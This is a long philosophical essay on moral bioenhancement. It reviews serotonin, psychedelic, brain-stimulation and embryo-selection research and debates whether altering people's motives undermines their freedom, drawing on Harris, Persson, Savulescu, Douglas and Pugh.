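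Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, replied that this reads far too much into the data. The dilemmas involved harming an innocent person, and people disagree about what is right in such cases. Hardly anyone thinks Schuringa was wrong to tackle the bomber, and the other passengers stayed in their seats out of fear. Citalopram also did not affect the moral decisions of people with low empathy, and Schuringa may have been one of them. Chan and Harris had themselves admitted that the example was imperfect, because Schuringa was also defending himself and the man he tackled was guilty.

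Kahane and Savulescu are right about Schuringa, though their point about empathy relies on the small subgroup in the 2010 study. Chan and Harris's claim about reasoning also goes beyond the data, because the experiment recorded people's answers, not how well they reasoned. A person can reason carefully and conclude that pushing the man is wrong.

### One result, two verdicts

Whether citalopram improved people's judgement in the footbridge case depends on whether pushing the man is wrong. A simple utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences, thinks that five lives outweigh one, and so would say that a drug that makes people refuse to push has damaged their judgement. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome, may hold that it is wrong to use an innocent man to stop the trolley, and so would say that the drug has improved their judgement.

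Utilitarians can also disagree with one another. Kahane and Savulescu point out that many forms of utilitarianism recommend whatever dispositions lead to the best results overall. People who find it very hard to injure others might do much more good over a lifetime than people who don't, even if they make a mistake in a rare trolley dilemma.

People disagree about fairness in the same way. Someone who accepts £2 out of £10 spares the proposer a loss of £8, which looks kind. But he also leaves the unfair offer unpunished, and if everybody did the same, greedy people would have little reason to make fair offers. A moral view centred on avoiding harm would approve of the change, while one centred on upholding fair treatment would not.

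Aversion to harm doesn't belong with Douglas's counter-moral emotions, because moral theories disagree about when people should override it. Impulsive aggression, one of his own examples, is a more promising target for a serotonin drug.

### Is the natural level the right one?

Kahane and Savulescu also replied that even if Chan and Harris are right that raising serotonin makes people morally worse, this is only an objection to raising it, not a reason to leave it alone. Lowering it might make people morally better, and tryptophan depletion can already lower it. Anyone who opposes changes in both directions has to think that the present level is the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

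There isn't even a single present level of serotonin, because it varies between people, over the course of a day and with diet. Domesticated chickpeas contain more tryptophan than wild ones, and some researchers think that ancient farmers selected them partly for their effects on the people who ate them. Genes may matter as well. *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Marsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2011), a small study, found that carriers of one version of a serotonin-related gene were more reluctant to approve of harming an innocent person to save others. Kahane and Savulescu ask whether it isn't disturbing that someone's answer to the footbridge case should depend partly on genetic luck.

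This argument works well against anyone who assumes existing motives are safe because they are natural. It is much less useful to a doctor, who can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower a patient's serotonin. A wrong guess could leave the patient worse than before, and deciding which guess is right may require settling the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists.

Lowering serotonin has drawbacks that Chan and Harris would recognize. In *Serotonin and Social Norms*, 32 volunteers played a game in which they harvested a shared resource that could run out. Eight of the 16 whose serotonin had been lowered by going without tryptophan used up the resource, compared with two of the other 16. The groups were small, but if serotonin helps people leave something for others, sustainability was an awkward example for Chan and Harris to use.

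### Attempts to confirm the results

Nobody seems to have repeated the citalopram experiments on the scale of Declerck's oxytocin study, and most of the later evidence comes from related experiments. *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity* (Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt, 2021) used a game in which each player chooses an aggressive or a cooperative strategy. After depletion, people were more inclined to answer expected aggression with aggression, which agrees with the 2008 result.

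Other drugs that act on serotonin also make people more tolerant of unfair offers. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* reports that volunteers on either drug rejected fewer unfair offers made to themselves. MDMA didn't significantly reduce rejections of unfair offers made to someone else, so people on it may forgive wrongs to themselves without giving up on fairness in general. Both drugs also have many other mental effects, so it is hard to attribute these results to serotonin alone.

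In *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, 73 volunteers imagined social situations involving unjust harm. Serotonin depletion increased guilt in those with high empathy and annoyance in those with more psychopathic traits. A change in serotonin might therefore improve one person's motives and worsen another's, as seems to happen with oxytocin.

Serotonin may also have less to do with fairness than these experiments suggest. Researchers measured serotonin and dopamine directly in the brains of patients with Parkinson's disease while they played the ultimatum game during brain surgery. The patients rejected more offers from humans than identical offers from a computer, which suggests that they were responding to unfair treatment by a person. According to *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, dopamine was higher overall when they played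 against humans, but serotonin was not.

### From one dose to years of treatment

A single-dose study can show that serotonin influences a choice within hours, but not that the influence lasts, because the brain adapts to a drug that someone takes every day. Crockett herself has warned that long-term effects sometimes differ markedly from short-term ones, and that patients may not respond as healthy volunteers do. *Disease, Normality, and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification* replies that an effect of one dose on a brain system involved in moral behaviour is still some evidence that regular use affects it too. That is right, but researchers have now tested longer treatment directly, with mixed results.

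In the most encouraging study, an early one that Siegel and Crockett describe, people became less selfish in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after two weeks on citalopram. Later results are less encouraging. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, gave 47 people extra tryptophan or a placebo for six days. Extra tryptophan should have acted like citalopram and reduced rejections in the ultimatum game, but the difference was not significant and went in the opposite direction. A week of citalopram didn't make people's first guesses about others' motives more charitable either, according to *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*.

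Longer treatment may dull people's reactions. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 people took either a placebo or escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, for at least three weeks. Those on the drug responded less to rewards and penalties. A 2025 study, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, found that people on the drug learned less from punishment, which doesn't obviously make them more averse to harm.

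The same may be true of sympathy. *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses* followed 29 depressed patients through three months of treatment. Before treatment, they responded to other people's pain much as healthy people did. Afterwards it distressed them less, though their response to their own pain didn't change. The study had no placebo group, so recovery from depression could have caused some of the difference. But if the drugs do reduce empathy over time, they could weaken the trait that seemed to make citalopram effective in the 2010 study. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) reviews attempts to increase empathy by drugs and other means, and describes their effects as "small to moderate, heterogeneous, and frequently transient".

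The best test of whether such a drug restrains real violence is an Australian trial reported in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 630 highly impulsive men, each with at least two convictions for violence. All of them took sertraline, another SSRI, for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue on 100 milligrams a day or switch to a placebo for a year. In that year, courts convicted 22.6% of the men on sertraline and 22.5% of those on placebo of a new violent offence.

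This doesn't prove that sertraline has no effect, because only 204 men were still engaged with the study after twelve months. If only a third of the men kept taking the drug and it cut their violent convictions by 30%, the overall rate would have fallen from 22.5% to about 20%, which the trial could easily have missed. But a moral treatment that most violent men stop taking would be of limited use to a legislator, even if it worked on the rest.

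The one hopeful result was that 28.2% of the sertraline group had a domestic violence conviction after two years, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would arise about 4% of the time. The researchers decided to look at two-year outcomes only after the trial had begun, and they examined several other outcomes, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

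Even a clear success would have applied mainly to impulsive violence. Crockett and colleagues note that serotonin is linked more strongly to violence in reaction to provocation than to violence planned for gain. The attacker whom Persson and Savulescu fear has to plan for months. If he also has little empathy, the 2010 study suggests that citalopram would hardly change his judgement, so a law requiring him to take it before cognitive enhancement would offer little protection.

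## Other means of changing motives, and how strong one would need to be

Besides drugs that act on oxytocin or serotonin, candidates for a moral treatment include psychedelics and electrical brain stimulation, which researchers have tried, and genetic selection of embryos, which some companies already offer to couples. The measured effects on motives have mostly been small. Whether small changes would be enough depends on how many dangerous people there are and how far they differ from everyone else.

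### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, alter perception and mood for several hours. Brian Earp, who with Douglas and Savulescu warned against simply giving people more empathy, has suggested psychedelics as moral enhancers. According to *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025), Earp wanted a biological treatment that does more than turn a single trait up or down. He wanted it to produce lasting improvements in moral conduct across many situations, without being just another cognitive enhancement.

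Streicher, Earp, Savulescu and colleagues give an example of how adjusting one trait can go wrong. A person made more empathetic may empathize with an abuser and fail to deal with the abuse.

Psychedelics are supposed to avoid this problem by working less directly. They stimulate a type of serotonin receptor and temporarily change how parts of the brain connect, which may help people break out of habitual ways of thinking. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* gives the drugs a "facilitating" role, in which people take them alongside psychotherapy or a spiritual practice and still have to think critically for themselves. The proposal covers only volunteers, not involuntary treatment of violent psychopaths, for example, so it doesn't address the people Persson and Savulescu fear most.

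Loosening someone's habits of thought could also change them for the worse. Streicher and colleagues mention that psychedelics may make users more suggestible, and so easier for unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders to exploit. A cult leader might use the drugs to recruit people for an attack.

The best recent test of whether psilocybin changes people's values is a trial in healthy volunteers (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*). Sixty people took a single dose of 10 or 25 milligrams, and 29 took a placebo. Twelve weeks later, they rated how much their concern for others had changed, on a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average was 0.66 after 25 milligrams, 0.53 after 10 milligrams and 0.15 after placebo.

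The same volunteers filled in a standard personality questionnaire before and after treatment. The higher-dose group's average agreeableness score fell by 0.67 points more than the placebo group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores on questionnaires about empathy and social responsibility showed no significant differences either. So people who took psilocybin thought they had come to care more about others, but they described themselves much as they had before. Most could probably tell they hadn't taken a placebo, and may have reported the change they expected.

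Jungwirth, von Rotz and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, used a more direct measure. They gave 51 depressed patients psilocybin or a placebo, along with four weeks of psychological support, and showed them photographs of people in emotional situations. The patients rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they felt for each person. Eight days after treatment, ratings were 1.12 points higher in the psilocybin group, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. The difference remained at two weeks, when measurements ended.

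That is a sizeable effect, but it came mainly from photographs of happy or calm people. The researchers found no reliable improvement with photographs of sad, angry or shocked people, and a moral treatment has to make people care about suffering. Greater empathy may also leave people's decisions unchanged. *Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, describes an earlier experiment in which psilocybin increased emotional empathy but didn't affect moral decision-making.

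### Stimulating the brain

Electrical stimulation has the advantage that researchers can aim it at particular brain regions. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) tested whether it could make people more generous. They had found in an earlier study that people were more altruistic when fast electrical rhythms in a frontal and a parietal region were more closely in step. To synchronize these rhythms, they placed electrodes over both regions in 44 students and applied weak currents that alternated 72 times a second. For comparison, they used a slower current and a sham treatment that switched on for only two seconds at a time.

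Each student made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. For example, a student might choose between getting 46 tokens while the stranger got 74, and getting 40 while the stranger got 90. The researchers counted a choice as altruistic if the student gave up money so that the stranger got more.

The students chose altruistically 16% of the time with the fast current and 15% with the sham. The increase came mainly from choices in which the student would get less than the stranger either way, where the rate rose from 10% to 12%, a standardized effect of 0.31. Each student faced about 52 such choices under each kind of stimulation, so the current produced roughly one extra altruistic choice per student. The overall difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, as in the 2005 oxytocin experiment.

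This may not have been a moral improvement. A student who already has less than the stranger, and gives up money so that the stranger gets more, makes the division more unequal. When the student had more, and an altruistic choice would have narrowed the gap, the stimulation made no clear difference. Someone who cares most about equality might think it increased the wrong kind of generosity.

Hu and colleagues measured choices only during the experiment, in blocks of about two minutes. They alternated real and sham stimulation to keep effects from carrying over, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone would stay more altruistic after taking the electrodes off. They also didn't record brain activity during stimulation, so they couldn't confirm that the rhythms had synchronized.

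The evidence on aggression is more discouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments in which volunteers received either a weak direct current to the brain or a sham. The average effect on anger and aggression was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.24. Negative numbers mean less aggression, so either a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. The average experiment had only 46 participants.

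In one of the more hopeful experiments, offenders received five days of stimulation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They reacted less aggressively to provocation than those who received sham stimulation. But Denson and colleagues point out that this region helps people weigh the costs and rewards of their actions. If revenge seems more rewarding than walking away, stimulating the region could make a person more aggressive. This is a serious problem for using the method on someone who already believes mass murder is worthwhile.

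Effects on empathy are also unreliable. Niazi reports that direct-current stimulation has small effects on empathy in laboratory tasks and that researchers struggle to reproduce the effects of particular electrode arrangements.

### What genes can predict

Persson and Savulescu argued that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, partly on the grounds that identical twins resemble each other in both. Twin studies usually compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably explain some of the difference between people in that trait.

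Reviewing such research in *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report that genes account for roughly 30 to 60% of the variation in personality traits. Growing up in the same home usually makes people no more alike in personality. The trait closest to altruism is agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies in 2002 and attributed about 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes.

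These figures show that genes matter but don't identify which ones. Early researchers looked for single genes with noticeable effects, such as the serotonin transporter gene that Marsh and colleagues linked to people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. According to Schwaba and colleagues, nearly all such findings about personality failed to replicate. Thousands of variants seem to be involved, each with a tiny effect.

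Researchers therefore use polygenic scores. They compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people, estimate how strongly each common variant is associated with a trait, and add up the estimates for the variants a person carries. The total predicts how that person will compare with others on that trait.

Some of a polygenic score's accuracy can come from family background instead of genes. If people with certain variants tend to grow up in richer homes, the score will partly predict the effects of money. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, notes that scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, but that most studies compare unrelated people. Embryos from the same parents would share a home, so anyone choosing among them needs to know how well a score predicts differences within a family.

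For intelligence, a recent score predicts differences between siblings fairly well. When two siblings differ by one standard deviation on the score, they differ on average by about 0.36 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. Correcting for the test's unreliability raises the estimate to about 0.45. The score is part of a commercial product, and its makers haven't published exactly how they build it.

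Genetic scores are much weaker predictors of character. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) note that DNA predicts cognitive and educational traits best. In *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, scores explained about 3% of the variation in agreeableness (a correlation of about 0.17) and 1% in conscientiousness. These figures come from unrelated people, but Schwaba and colleagues find little sign that family environment inflates genetic effects on personality, so the scores may predict differences between siblings about as well.

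### Choosing among ten embryos

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes companies that sell this kind of selection. A legislator could apply bundling by letting couples select for intelligence only if they also select for good character.

Suppose a couple has ten healthy embryos. If their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the embryo with the highest intelligence score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the average for the ten. Now suppose the couple has to give equal weight to an uncorrelated score for agreeableness. The winning embryo will be 1.54 standard deviations above average on the combined score, but only

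1.54 / √2 ≈ 1.09

standard deviations above average on each separate score. That is about 71% of the advantage the couple could have had by selecting on either one alone.

Turning these advantages into expected traits takes two adjustments. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the gain depends on how much genetic variation there is within a family and how accurate the score is there. Embryos from one couple vary less than the whole population, by a factor that also happens to be about 0.71, so we multiply by that factor and then by the score's accuracy, which is 0.45 for intelligence and 0.17 for agreeableness.

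| What the couple selects for | Expected gain in intelligence | Expected gain in agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence only | 7.3 IQ points | None |
| Agreeableness only | None | 0.19 standard deviations |
| Both, with equal weight | 5.2 IQ points | 0.13 standard deviations |

With bundling, the couple would give up about two IQ points, and a child who would have been exactly average in agreeableness would move from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, a change the parents would probably never notice. To get equal gains in both traits, measured in standard deviations, they would have to weight agreeableness so heavily that they lost nearly two-thirds of the gain in intelligence.

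Better scores would help, but only up to a point. Common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in a typical personality trait. A score that captured all of this 10% would raise the gain in agreeableness under equal weighting from 0.13 to 0.24 standard deviations. To do much better, researchers would have to measure rare variants and other genetic differences that current scores mostly miss.

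Embryo selection also couldn't help an adult who wanted a cognitive treatment satisfy a moral condition, because it changes which child is born rather than anyone's motives. Agreeableness isn't the same as goodness, since a trusting and respectful person may go along with a cruel government.

### How small changes affect the extremes

Small average changes are more useful than they look, because they can greatly reduce the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that everyone has some degree of a destructive trait, such as willingness to kill on a vast scale, that the trait follows a normal distribution, and that only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average are dangerous. In a population of one million, that is about 32 people. If a treatment lowers everyone's level by 0.3 standard deviations, only the about nine people who started more than 4.3 standard deviations above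 the original average are still dangerous.

| What the treatment does | Dangerous people per million |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 |
| Lowers everyone by 0.1 standard deviations | 21 |
| Lowers everyone by 0.3 | 9 |
| Lowers everyone by 1 | 0.3 |
| Lowers the average by 0.3 but widens the spread by 10% | 46 |

The best argument for a weak moral treatment is that a change of 0.3 standard deviations would be hard to notice in any one person, yet would cut the number of dangerous people by almost three-quarters. If each dangerous person had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk would fall from about 27% to 9%. A change of one standard deviation would cut their number about a hundredfold.

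The last row shows how the same treatment could backfire. People respond differently to drugs, and serotonin and oxytocin may even have opposite effects in different people. If responses vary enough to widen the spread by 10%, about a quarter of people get worse, and the number of dangerous people rises from 32 to 46. The average person still improves, so the treatment would look successful in a trial that reported only the average.

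The calculation also depends on the bell curve being accurate far from the middle, where it is least reliable. Many human traits roughly follow a normal distribution among ordinary people, but researchers would need to test millions of people to check whether this holds at 4 standard deviations. If the numbers fall off more slowly, as in a Laplace distribution, lowering everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations removes only about a third of the dangerous people. Dangerous people also may not belong to the same distribution as everyone else. A man who wants to end the world because of a delusion may not simply have more of an ordinary trait, and a drug that makes ordinary people kinder might do nothing for him.

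Measured against how much students differ in altruism, the effect Hu and colleagues found was only about 0.15 standard deviations, and it may have lasted only minutes. Their figure of 0.31 should not be used directly in this calculation because it compares the average change with how much that change varied between students.

Bundling through embryo selection raises another problem because it also increases intelligence. Suppose, generously, that the destructive trait is simply the opposite of agreeableness, and that every child in a future generation comes from the equal-weight selection described above. The number of dangerous people per million falls from 32 to about 18, but the share of people with an IQ above 145 roughly triples. If the two traits are independent, the number of people who are both dangerous and that intelligent rises by about two-thirds. Under these assumptions, equal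 weighting worsens the threat that worried Persson and Savulescu.

### The baby and the bathwater

Even a treatment that is strong enough could remove something people need. Harris feared that moral bioenhancement would do this, because he thought the traits that lead to wickedness are the same ones that virtue requires. He also doubted that any treatment could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, and he worried that it might weaken the ties between relatives.

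Persson and Savulescu accept that more altruism and a stronger sense of justice would weaken family ties to some extent. They think this would be good where those ties lead to nepotism, as when a mayor gives every contract to his cousins. They also think people can be moral without all their present traits. Some anger is necessary, because it can make offenders change their ways, but low empathy and a strong tendency towards physical violence are not. A sense of justice should keep anger in proportion to the offence and direct it at people who deserve it.

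They cite differences between men and women as evidence that such a combination is possible. They believe that women are on average more altruistic and less physically aggressive, and suggest making other men more like the men who already resemble women in these respects. Even if that generalization is wrong, many gentle, empathetic people still get angry at injustice. This undermines Harris's claim that virtue and wickedness need the same traits, but it doesn't show that anyone could develop a treatment precise enough to produce that combination in someone who lacks it, which he doubts.

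Drugs that lower sexual drive in offenders are among the narrowest existing treatments, since they act mainly on one desire that is closely connected to the crime. Yet Persson and Savulescu concede that the drugs also deprive a man of sexual enjoyment with adults. They would prefer a drug that redirected his desire towards adults, but none exists. If doctors can't suppress a harmful sexual desire without suppressing a harmless one, they will probably find it even harder to suppress hatred of a minority without suppressing anger at the people who persecute it.

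Genetic selection is even less precise. Schwaba and colleagues describe anger as a combination of low agreeableness and high neuroticism, so parents who selected for agreeableness would probably have children who feel slightly less anger of every kind. Genetic variants associated with personality are also associated with many social, economic and medical outcomes. Persson and Savulescu reply that cognitive enhancement, which Harris supports, also carries risks. That is fair, but it gives a legislator no reason to make people accept the risks of altering their motives as well.

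### What a usable treatment would have to show

Kudlek proposes three standards for judging a moral treatment. It should be coherent, feasible and effective; it should not conflict with fundamental moral values; and it should be compatible with equality and justice. She claims only that meeting these standards would weaken the case for ruling a treatment out altogether, not that it would make the treatment permissible.

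She tries them out on an imaginary woman, Jane, who intends to commit a terrorist attack on her own but agrees to a treatment that increases her altruism and strengthens her sense of justice. The treatment succeeds if Jane recognizes that her plan is wrong and gives it up, but it could easily make her more devoted to her cause, since terrorists often believe they are fighting for justice and may feel intense sympathy for the people they claim to defend. Even if Jane gave up her plan, Kudlek would ask whether the treatment had undermined her moral responsibility, and whether anybody had forced her into it or stigmatized her for having it.

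A treatment therefore has to work on people like Jane, and ordinary trials can't show that it does. If only 32 people in a million are dangerous, a trial of 10,000 volunteers will most likely include none of them. Researchers could instead study the closest available group, violent offenders with low empathy, but even a clear success would leave some doubt about whether the treatment would work on a patient loner with no criminal record. A treatment that worked only on decent people could even do harm. Kudlek mentions the worry that the virtuous would become easier for the vicious to exploit.

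The effect also has to last. Cognitive enhancement might be permanent, while someone on a moral drug can stop taking it as soon as the authorities stop checking. Psilocybin is attractive because a single dose might have effects for months, but the only lasting change found in the twelve-week trial was in people's own reports of how they had changed. A better trial would follow people for years and ask their families and colleagues how they behave, without telling them who had received the treatment.

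Researchers would also have to check that the treatment hadn't removed anything valuable. In most of the experiments described here, any fall in aggression or rise in generosity counts as good, so the results can't distinguish a better person from a more submissive one. A useful test would include situations in which the right response is to get angry, refuse or fight back. For example, an accountant who has taken the treatment and discovers that her employer is stealing from its pension fund should still be angry enough to report it.

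## The freedom to fall

Harris would object even if someone developed a treatment that lasted, worked on dangerous people and left their justified anger intact. He believes that directly changing a person's motives takes away her freedom to do wrong, and that her good behaviour is worth very little without that freedom.

### Milton's God and Harris's argument

In Book III of *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's 1667 epic poem, God watches Satan fly towards the newly made world and foresees that Adam and Eve will give in to temptation. He insists that this will be their own fault, because he made them "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", meaning that they had everything they needed to resist. God could have made creatures unable to disobey, but he says he would have taken no pleasure in their obedience, because they would have been serving necessity and not him.

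Harris doesn't rely on Milton's theology. He keeps the idea that goodness has no worth in someone who can't be anything else, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person acts virtuously only if she chooses to do right.
2. She chooses to do right only if she could have chosen to do wrong.
3. A treatment that changes her motives directly makes her unable to choose wrong.
4. So her good behaviour after the treatment isn't virtuous.
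5. This loss matters more than the safety gained, so people shouldn't use such treatments.

"There is no virtue in doing what you must," Harris wrote. The last step also depends on a claim about how much freedom is worth. Harris said that freedom is at least as precious as life and that he wouldn't want to sacrifice it for survival.

The argument covers only direct changes. Harris would accept a drug that made a man less xenophobic by helping him see that his beliefs about foreigners were false. He later weakened the third step. *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (Diéguez and Véliz, 2017) reports that he came to say moral enhancement would remove "some significant measure of our freedom", not all of it.

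Harris's critics often answer different objections, because "freedom" can mean several things. He might mean that the treated person can no longer choose otherwise, that her good acts have lost their value, or that she no longer acts on her own reasoning.

### What Alex loses

The best-known fictional case is Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state gives Alex, a violent teenager, an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, as soon as he intends to hurt someone, he feels too sick to go through with it. The prison chaplain complains that Alex has lost the power to choose.

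Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, agrees with the philosopher McMillan that the chaplain has made a factual mistake. Alex can still choose violence, but nausea stops him from carrying it out. He has lost freedom of action, the freedom to do a thing, but kept freedom of choice, the freedom to decide on it. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that alters Alex's feelings so that he never decides to hurt anyone. That would take away his freedom of choice. Douglas would count only this revised version as a moral enhancement, since the original leaves Alex's motives as bad as before.

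The philosopher Michael Hauskeller used *A Clockwork Orange* to argue that moral freedom is valuable in itself, an argument now known as the "Little Alex" problem. After his treatment, Alex harms nobody, yet many readers feel that he has lost something important. John Danaher replied that moral freedom is more like a catalyst. Choosing freely makes a kind act better and a murder worse, so the value of the freedom depends on what people do with it. Danaher also doubted that moral enhancement must destroy this freedom.

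If Danaher is right about the catalyst, people who would have behaved well anyway have the most to lose from a treatment that removes moral freedom. Alex has much less to lose, because he mostly used his freedom to beat up strangers. This is a reason, separate from the calculation of risk, to treat a few dangerous people instead of everyone.

The novel is also a poor test of what freedom alone is worth. The Ludovico technique spoils the music Alex loves and leaves him unable to defend himself when his former victims attack him. A reader could pity him for both without caring whether he is free to commit assault.

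### Would better motives make anyone less free?

Persson and Savulescu first answered Harris with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, a well-judged treatment would only cause them to do what they believe is right more often, and they would be acting as a morally perfect person already does. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, the treatment could never be fully effective, because their freedom would limit it. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral bioenhancement doesn't reduce freedom on either view.

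The first half proves too much. A hypnotist who makes a woman want to give him her savings has also only changed the causes of her choice, but hardly anyone would say she gave him the money freely. How she came to have the desire must matter too. Diéguez and Véliz discuss a version of this objection by Christoph Bublitz, who points out that two people with identical minds at a given moment could still differ in responsibility, because one of them got her preferences through manipulation.

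The second half assumes that a treatment can't remove the openness that freedom requires. Suppose an angry father has a 10% chance of hitting his son, and nothing yet determines whether he will. A drug that cuts the chance to 1% leaves the matter open, but one that cuts it to zero does not. Persson and Savulescu can't rule out the stronger drug by saying that it would be incompatible with freedom, because that is what Harris fears.

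So the dilemma is a much better defence of weak treatments than of strong ones. No treatment that researchers have tested comes close to removing a choice. In the Australian sertraline trial, more than a fifth of the men given the drug were convicted of a new violent offence within a year, so they were evidently still able to choose violence.

Persson and Savulescu's other reply is more powerful and also applies to strong treatments. A thoroughly kind woman would find it psychologically impossible to torture a cat, even with nobody physically stopping her. They say that cruelty would be impossible for morally enhanced people in the same sense, and that such people aren't necessarily less free than those who sometimes give in to temptation.

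This is a problem for Harris's second and third steps taken together. If choosing to do right requires that doing wrong be a real psychological possibility, then the kind woman shows no virtue in leaving the cat alone, which is absurd. If it requires only that she would torture the cat if she decided to, then she meets that requirement, but so does someone whose kindness comes from a drug.

Diéguez and Véliz make the same point about whole societies. Homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the last few centuries, partly because of better schooling, higher living standards and legal reform. The average person is less likely to commit murder than his ancestors were, but it would be strange to call him less free.

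Diéguez and Véliz also compare two dollar shops that sell the same 99 items, except that one also sells rat poison. A woman with no rats buys the same chocolate in either, and it seems absurd to call her less free in the shop without the poison. The example is less convincing than it looks, because she has no use for poison. A woman planning to kill her husband would notice that it was missing, and Harris cares about people who might want to do wrong.

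Their next suggestion, that reducing hatred and fear can give people more options, is better. A woman whose rival is making her life impossible may see only two options, leaving town or killing him. With less hatred and fear, she might see that she could also try to persuade him or make amends. She would then lose the option of killing him but gain others. Harris could answer that no number of decent options can replace the freedom to do wrong, but he would need to explain why.

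### Freeing people from their own emotions

Douglas thinks that some treatments would make people freer. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, he describes James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment and knows it still affects him. James recommends harsher sentences for African-American defendants and advises jurors in ways that suggest a guilty verdict. A drug would reduce the bias. If James takes it, he can still pass any sentence he could before, but an emotion he rejects no longer pushes him towards the harsh ones. Douglas finds it hard to see how the drug makes James less free to act immorally.

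He contrasts this with a treatment that gives someone a powerful desire to donate to charity. That might restrict her freedom, because the new desire could override what she really wants. So it may matter whether a treatment adds a motive or removes an obstacle, even if both lead to better behaviour.

Douglas's reply works best for people who already disown their bad motives. A proud racist doesn't experience his hatred as an obstacle, and a drug that removed it would change what he cares about. The same goes for a man who has thought carefully about mass murder and approves of it. Treatment would therefore most clearly increase the freedom of people like James, while people who might cause a catastrophe could more plausibly say it had reduced theirs.

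Douglas's second reply is that the loss of freedom in such cases may be worth bearing. If you see one person about to murder another, you should step in, even though you restrict the murderer's freedom to do evil. Philosophers have long made the same point against believers who say that God permits evil for the sake of human freedom. David DeGrazia agrees that good behaviour matters a great deal however free it is, and warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom" (quoted by Specker and colleagues).

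Harris doesn't accept this trade. He says he would rather be free than survive, but that shows only how he would risk his own life. When someone exercises the freedom to murder, the victim loses her life and all of her freedom. Even someone who cared only about freedom would have to count that loss against the freedom to murder.

### Choices that make a difference

Pugh looks for a better reason why Harris might rank this freedom so highly. Harris's remarks seem to conflict. He says that virtue requires the freedom to fall, but when Persson and Savulescu took him to be talking about praise, he replied that the issue was liberty and not "the state of the soul of the agent". Pugh reconciles these remarks using Aristotle's view that people flourish by acting virtuously, not merely by having a virtuous character. On this view, a brave woman who sleeps through her whole life doesn't flourish,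 even though she has a virtuous character.

On this reading, a person is a full moral agent only if her choices can make a difference to what happens. If the same good result would have come about whatever she decided, she isn't responsible for it in the way that matters to Harris. To flourish, everyone needs this kind of freedom, including people who never want to do wrong, which would explain why he values it so highly.

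Pugh himself sees several problems with the view. Aristotle thought that virtuous activity also depends on things like friends and money, and criminals can take those away, so preventing serious crimes might protect more flourishing than it destroys. The view also rests on a disputed theory of responsibility. Some philosophers think a person is responsible for an act if she controls whether she is its author, even if something else would have produced the act without her. A utilitarian who measures well-being by pleasure also has no reason to accept Aristotle's account of a good life.

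This reading is also hard to use against drugs. Suppose a nurse takes a treatment that makes her more sympathetic, and she then stays after her shift to sit with a dying man. He would have died alone if she had gone home, so her choice changed how he died, even though a drug helped her make it. The Aristotelian reading gives Harris a good objection to a device that would guarantee the right outcome whatever people chose, but hardly any objection to a change in motives.

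### Bypassing reason

In later papers Harris put more weight on reasoning. He complained that moral bioenhancement is "designed to bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes". Diéguez and Véliz explain that this complaint is more about self-determination than the number of options a person has. For Harris, the freedom to fall now meant deciding for reasons, after working out what would be best all things considered. This is close to Milton, whose God says that "reason also is choice".

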